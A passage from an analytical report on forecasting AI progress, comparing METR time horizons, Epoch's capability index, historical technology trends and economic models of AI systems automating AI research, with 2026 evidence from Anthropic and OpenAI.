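Scores on other tests have risen nearly as fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Researchers can replace a test once models approach 100%, but the old and new scores don't form one continuous record.

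Percentages and time horizons can also describe the same progress. Suppose a test's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 1,000 minutes. Each extra 10 percentage points then corresponds to a doubling of the horizon, so if successive models gained 10 points every seven months, their horizon would grow exponentially. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism, finding that accuracy on one of METR's task sets was enough to predict the exponential trend. The trend's shape therefore comes partly from the decision to measure difficulty in human time, though this doesn't make the trend false.

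### Indexes that combine many tests

Epoch AI joins old and new tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs scores on at least four tests from a collection of more than three dozen. The index gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best reproduce the scores through a logistic curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

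where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models have taken more than one test, a model that has only taken hard tests can still be compared with one that has only taken easy ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI reports that the best score rose linearly by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before then, it rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted its line to models released up to June 2026, and the line predicted a best score of 165.6 for September. That month, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, so the prediction was close, though it covered only a short period.

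Linear growth in the ECI is consistent with exponential growth in the time horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points while the horizon doubled about six times. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose by 16 points while the horizon doubled about three and a half times. Both periods work out to roughly four points per doubling. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 104 days, and 6 points a year to a doubling every 243 days, which are close to the rates in METR's data. The two measures therefore mostly agree, and forecasters who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential may be describing the same events.

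The date of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Epoch AI had earlier placed it near April 2024, and a December 2025 version of its *Machine Learning Trends* dated it to the start of 2024. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training may have neglected this kind of task, but the benchmark also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably.

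There may have been another speed-up within Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch AI's public scores also suggest a speed-up. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to November 2025, then by 23 points a year until June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind the leader and ended it in front, so some of its acceleration was catching up. The best score from any company stayed close to a single straight line across both periods.

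### The dispute over the shape of the curve

METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because an exponential described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and early data can't show where growth would level off.

The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 has already failed. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. Theirs turned in June 2025, when the best horizon was about two hours, so its ceiling would be about four hours. Within months, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above five. A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling could still be right. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, fitted one, also in February 2026, with a ceiling of about 17 days.

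The same blog preferred a superexponential curve, in which the doubling time had fallen to about 77 days and was still shrinking. It relied partly on the jump from 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in 56 days, a doubling time of 49 days. Those two points can't support such a precise rate. METR soon corrected the Opus 4.6 estimate to about 720 minutes, and the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was below the estimate for GPT-5.2.

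An older superexponential forecast did badly. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, so the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year. This is evidence against that curve, but not against a slower acceleration.

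*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also fits an exponential to the 80% time horizons of ten GPT models and projects it to the end of 2030. It adds little to the dispute because it considers no other curve and leaves out 22 of the 32 models in METR's data.

The data now make both a constant doubling time of seven months and a ceiling of a few hours unlikely. They can't yet distinguish a gradual acceleration from a single break in 2024. For example, a horizon that currently doubles every 106 days would be about 11 times as long in a year if that rate held, and about 16 times as long if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. That difference, a factor of 1.5, is smaller than the uncertainty in a single recent horizon. After two years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of 18.

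Whether the speed-up lasts depends on its cause. Developers trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and they expanded this training very quickly from a small base. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If this expansion caused the speed-up, the burst would be temporary and slower exponential growth would follow. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, however, the doubling time could keep falling.

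### How the AI record compares with older ones

AI capabilities have doubled far more often per year than most older technologies did, so a short record can still contain many doublings.

| Measure | Years | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 31 years | 17 |
| Scientific papers, running total | 1952–2018 | 14 years | 5 |
| Intel processors, transistors | 1971–2000 | 2 years | 14 |
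| Computer power per dollar | 1945–2006 | 1.5 years | 40 |
| AI training compute | 2010–2024 | 5–6 months | about 30 |
| AI time horizon | 2019–2026 | 7 months, later 3–4 | about 15 |

By this count, seven years of time horizons are comparable to five centuries of clocks. But seven years leave much less time for wars, recessions and shortages to affect the trend. The clock record is long enough to show that improvement slowed after 1758, and the computing record includes decades of both fast and slow growth. The time-horizon record covers one major change in training methods but no long fall in investment, so it gives little evidence of how the trend would respond to such a fall.

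AI's faster progress has come with much faster growth in research effort than chipmaking had. Chipmakers increased their research effort about 7% a year to keep transistor density growing exponentially. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of AI research labor at about 2.4-fold a year, with a range from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold. Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistor density in chipmaking, but only a little over two doublings of the time horizon in AI. Because density and time horizon are such different measures, these ratios don't show which field's research was more productive.

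The same paper uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional compute for the rest. Assuming that split applies to the 131-day doubling time, the horizon would double about every 285 days if compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate. If only spending stopped growing, and chips kept providing 49% more performance per dollar each year, it would double about every 217 days, almost exactly the original seven months. Both doubling times are probably too short, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and a company that froze its spending would be unlikely to keep doubling its research staff.

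## What the historical record implies for AI forecasts

People draw opposite forecasts of AI from the same history. Some expect AI's exponential trend to continue because such trends persist, while others expect it to slow soon because every exponential trend eventually does. Others make a narrower argument that ties AI progress to growing compute and spending. Some forecasters reject all of these arguments and say history is a poor guide, because no earlier technology could do research.

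### The argument that trends persist

This argument assumes that a technology that has improved exponentially for years will usually keep doing so, and that AI is such a technology. Farmer and Lafond's tests are the best support for the first premise, since their forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias. But Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs never fell, and they forecast costs, not capabilities.

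The premise also leaves open how long trends last. The table sets METR's time horizon beside four earlier trends that eventually slowed.

| Measure | Growth before the slowdown | Doublings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock accuracy | 1580–1758 | 8 | Growth fell from 3.2% to 1.3% a year |
| Air speed | 1884–1965 | 9 | The record barely rose again |
| Components on a chip | 1959–1975 | 16 | Doubling time rose from one year to two |
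| Computer power per dollar | 1945–2005 | about 40 | CPU growth fell by more than half |
| AI time horizon | 2019–2026 | about 15 | Unknown |

The AI trend is many years younger than any of the four historical trends was when it slowed, but it has already gone through more doublings than clocks and aircraft had by the time they slowed. Years are the better measure if trends end because of wars, recessions or a loss of interest, while doublings are better if trends end because engineers use up the available improvements. The four cases aren't enough to determine which measure is better, and because all four trends slowed, they don't show how often trends do.

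Even someone who accepts the argument has to judge which trend will persist. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would grow in three years to about eight months of full-time work at the old doubling time of seven months, or to about 20 years of work at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Either number would also be hard to interpret. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) belong to the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would let an AI company do without human programmers.

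### The argument that every exponential bends

Nothing physical can grow exponentially forever, but AI will slow soon only if it is already near its ceiling, and we can't establish that from the historical record. Fitted S-curves tend to place the turning point near the date of the forecast, and the one that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons failed within months. Growth rates can also rise, as they did in computing in the 1940s.

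A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend could assume that we are equally likely to be at any point in its life. A trend that has lasted T years then has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. For a seven-year trend, that is about 13% for the next year and 30% for the next three years. If the present trend instead began with the speed-up of 2024, about two and a half years ago, the chances are 29% and 55%. These numbers are only a starting point, but they don't justify the near certainty, which some people infer from the word "exponential", that the trend will continue or that it will soon end.

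### The argument from compute and spending

The argument from compute is stronger because it includes a cause for a slowdown. Its premises are that AI progress needs rapid growth in compute and spending, that this growth must slow, and that nothing will replace it.

The first premise is at least half right. If better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, compute accounts for the other 54%, and researchers also need compute to find the algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model the growth of the time horizon as proportional to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the model predicts that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon about seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies. But the model assumes that AI cannot speed up AI research, and that the horizon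 grew at a constant rate through 2025. METR's later data make the second assumption doubtful.

On the second premise, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and progress to slow with it unless AI took over some of the research. However, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The cost of the largest training runs had been growing only 2.4-fold a year, so revenue was rising fast enough to pay for more of them.

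Revenue growth has limits too. At eightfold a year, $50 billion would become $25.6 trillion in three years, roughly a fifth of the world's output. There are already some signs of strain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Spending growth will probably slow within a few years, but whether progress slows too depends on the third premise, that nothing else can replace the missing growth in inputs. The obvious possible replacement is AI that does research.

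### A model of AI that does research

In the past, research effort came from people, and companies could increase it only by hiring more of them. With AI, better software could let the same chips run more AI researchers, so that technology raises its own research effort. Economists often model progress as

dA/dt = c·A^φ·R^λ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if existing technology makes further progress easier, and negative if the easy improvements run out quickly enough to outweigh that help. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as in Bloom and colleagues' model, which is the same one with φ = 1 − β.

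If R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). Growth therefore speeds up if φ + λ is above 1, stays exponential if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1. In each example below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| φ | λ | φ + λ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 10.1 months | 6 months | 44 months |
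| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 87 months |

In the top row, A becomes infinite after about 75 months, so that row can describe only a limited period. Kremer's loop between people and ideas is a more extreme version, with both exponents equal to 1. Automating research is not enough to produce an explosion. In the bottom row, AI does the research, but progress still slows because each improvement makes the next one so much harder that the added researchers can't compensate.

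The American economy looks like an extreme case of the bottom row. With β at 3.1 and no duplication, φ + λ is −1.1, and each doubling of productivity would cut its growth rate by about three-quarters. Software may be quite different. A useful summary is r = λ/(1 − φ), the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort when both grow steadily. If φ is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1.

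*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year and AI research labor about 2.4-fold. If labor is the only input, r is ln 2.5/ln 2.4, or 1.05, almost exactly at the threshold. The paper's ranges for the two growth rates give values of r from about 0.35 to 3.1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization, assumed a similar range in a 2025 model, from 0.4 to 3.6 with 1.2 in the middle. Both ranges include values on either side of the threshold, so the loop could speed up or slow down.

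### The objection that experiments need compute

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so if a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, they would have to wait to run experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of labor times compute. If compute stays fixed, doubling A raises R by only 41%, and growth speeds up only if φ + λ/2 is above 1. That sum is exactly 1 in the top row of the table, so growth in that case no longer accelerates.

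The objection also lowers the estimate of r itself, because past progress used growing compute as well as growing labor. If compute for experiments grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity did, r falls from 1.05 to about 0.9, while the threshold rises to 2. Only the most favorable figures in the ranges would still give acceleration. This result depends heavily on the square root, which is an assumption. Labor can replace compute more easily than the square root implies if AI researchers can learn more from each experiment, but less easily if some experiments have to be as large as the models they are meant to improve.

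Anthropic accepts part of the objection. According to The Decoder, compute is the only limit on the pace of AI development in Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to track how much AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. The company's model, Claude, studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated each task from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% by August, a figure also reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). More than 90% of the work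 involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

The share rose fast, but two dates are not enough for a forecast. If it gains 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead all of the work by about February 2028. If the odds instead keep rising by the same factor every six months, Claude will lead about 92% of the work by about February 2027. Claude also graded its own work, and the share of work it leads doesn't measure how much faster that work gets done.

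METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

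The share matters because other inputs could have produced the same acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model Tadepalli uses, twice the expected amount of experimental compute would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

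Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which is hard to believe. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies their work is about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

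If the effects of AI labor and extra compute multiply, their combined effect is about 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers but not its figure for Anthropic. The low estimate may be too low, though, because it comes from a different company and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the acceleration as evidence against the most extreme version of the compute objection, in which extra labor barely helps. Progress roughly doubled in speed while growth in training compute did not speed up. But the acceleration does not test the milder version, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that it is still uncertain whether fully automated research would keep accelerating.

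Controlled tests avoid the problem of separating causes. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using an AI model that METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more, but it covers only one task, which had an obvious measure of success.

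### Research taste

A good researcher also has to decide which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. They recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the experts' best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching the experts' score with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

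By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final scores, the same models on the same tasks showed no break in trend, doubling every 14.6 months. Both results can be right because, when scores have nearly leveled off by the end of a run, a slightly better researcher can reach the old final score in half the time and still finish only slightly higher. Efficiency is the more relevant measure for the feedback loop, because halving the compute each experiment needs is like having twice as many chips. But the final score matters more for forecasting whether AI will discover things that people could not.

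*TasteVal* also gives the models their problems, and they seem to be worse at choosing their own. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. This comparison partly measures conformity, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would also score badly. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence from another test and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

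### Coding, testing and review

When one part of research speeds up, the parts that remain slow limit the overall gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Kwa makes this point about Anthropic, where engineers now produce far more code. Companies can test more ideas with the extra code, but they may find good ones about as often as before. Human review can also limit the gains, as in a study listed by AI Forecast Ledger in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software.

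Other sciences may face the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. It also calls for new ways to keep peer review working.

AI research is less exposed to this problem than biology, because a computer can run and score many of its experiments. AI research could therefore accelerate before other sciences do. For the same reason, a speed-up at Anthropic is weak evidence that drug development will speed up, since researchers there must wait for cells to grow and patients to respond.

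### Slow diffusion and automated research

The two best-known forecasts of AI's effects rely on different historical rates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and base their forecast on how fast past technologies spread. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous. They note that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

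The AI Futures Project uses recent rates of improvement to forecast AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows when they expect AI to be able to replace the best researchers, under several methods.

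| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI companies' self-reported gains from AI exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

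The methods' close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced them most, and they take it to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If Tadepalli's lower estimate is right, the full model's date would be considerably later, and some of the other dates would also be later.

Their record also shows how sensitive such forecasts are. In the original scenario, AI automated its own research in 2027. By early 2026, measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold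 by November. Revising a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but a model that gave such low odds in August is a weak basis for naming a month in 2027.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answered Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that AI was already spreading unusually fast, because people such as doctors use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve them. Against forecasts like *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success on tests exaggerates how useful AI is in real work. Naam has since found some support for this. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied.

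The two sides disagree less about history than their conclusions suggest. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. In Schön's terms, the AI Futures Project is mainly forecasting invention, while Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting diffusion. An AI system that does AI research would need to spread only within the few companies that build AI, so the forty years factories took to adopt electric power are little evidence against such a system arriving in 2027.

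Diffusion matters much more for the forecast that AI will beat experts at virtually everything before 2028. People who expect superintelligence later often argue that an AI company could automate its own research and still lack data about work in other fields. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but takes no firm position on it, and notes that METR's assessment did not address it. If AI has to learn surgery or construction partly from practice, AI companies would need hospitals and builders to use it first. Slow diffusion would then delay the capabilities as well as their effects.
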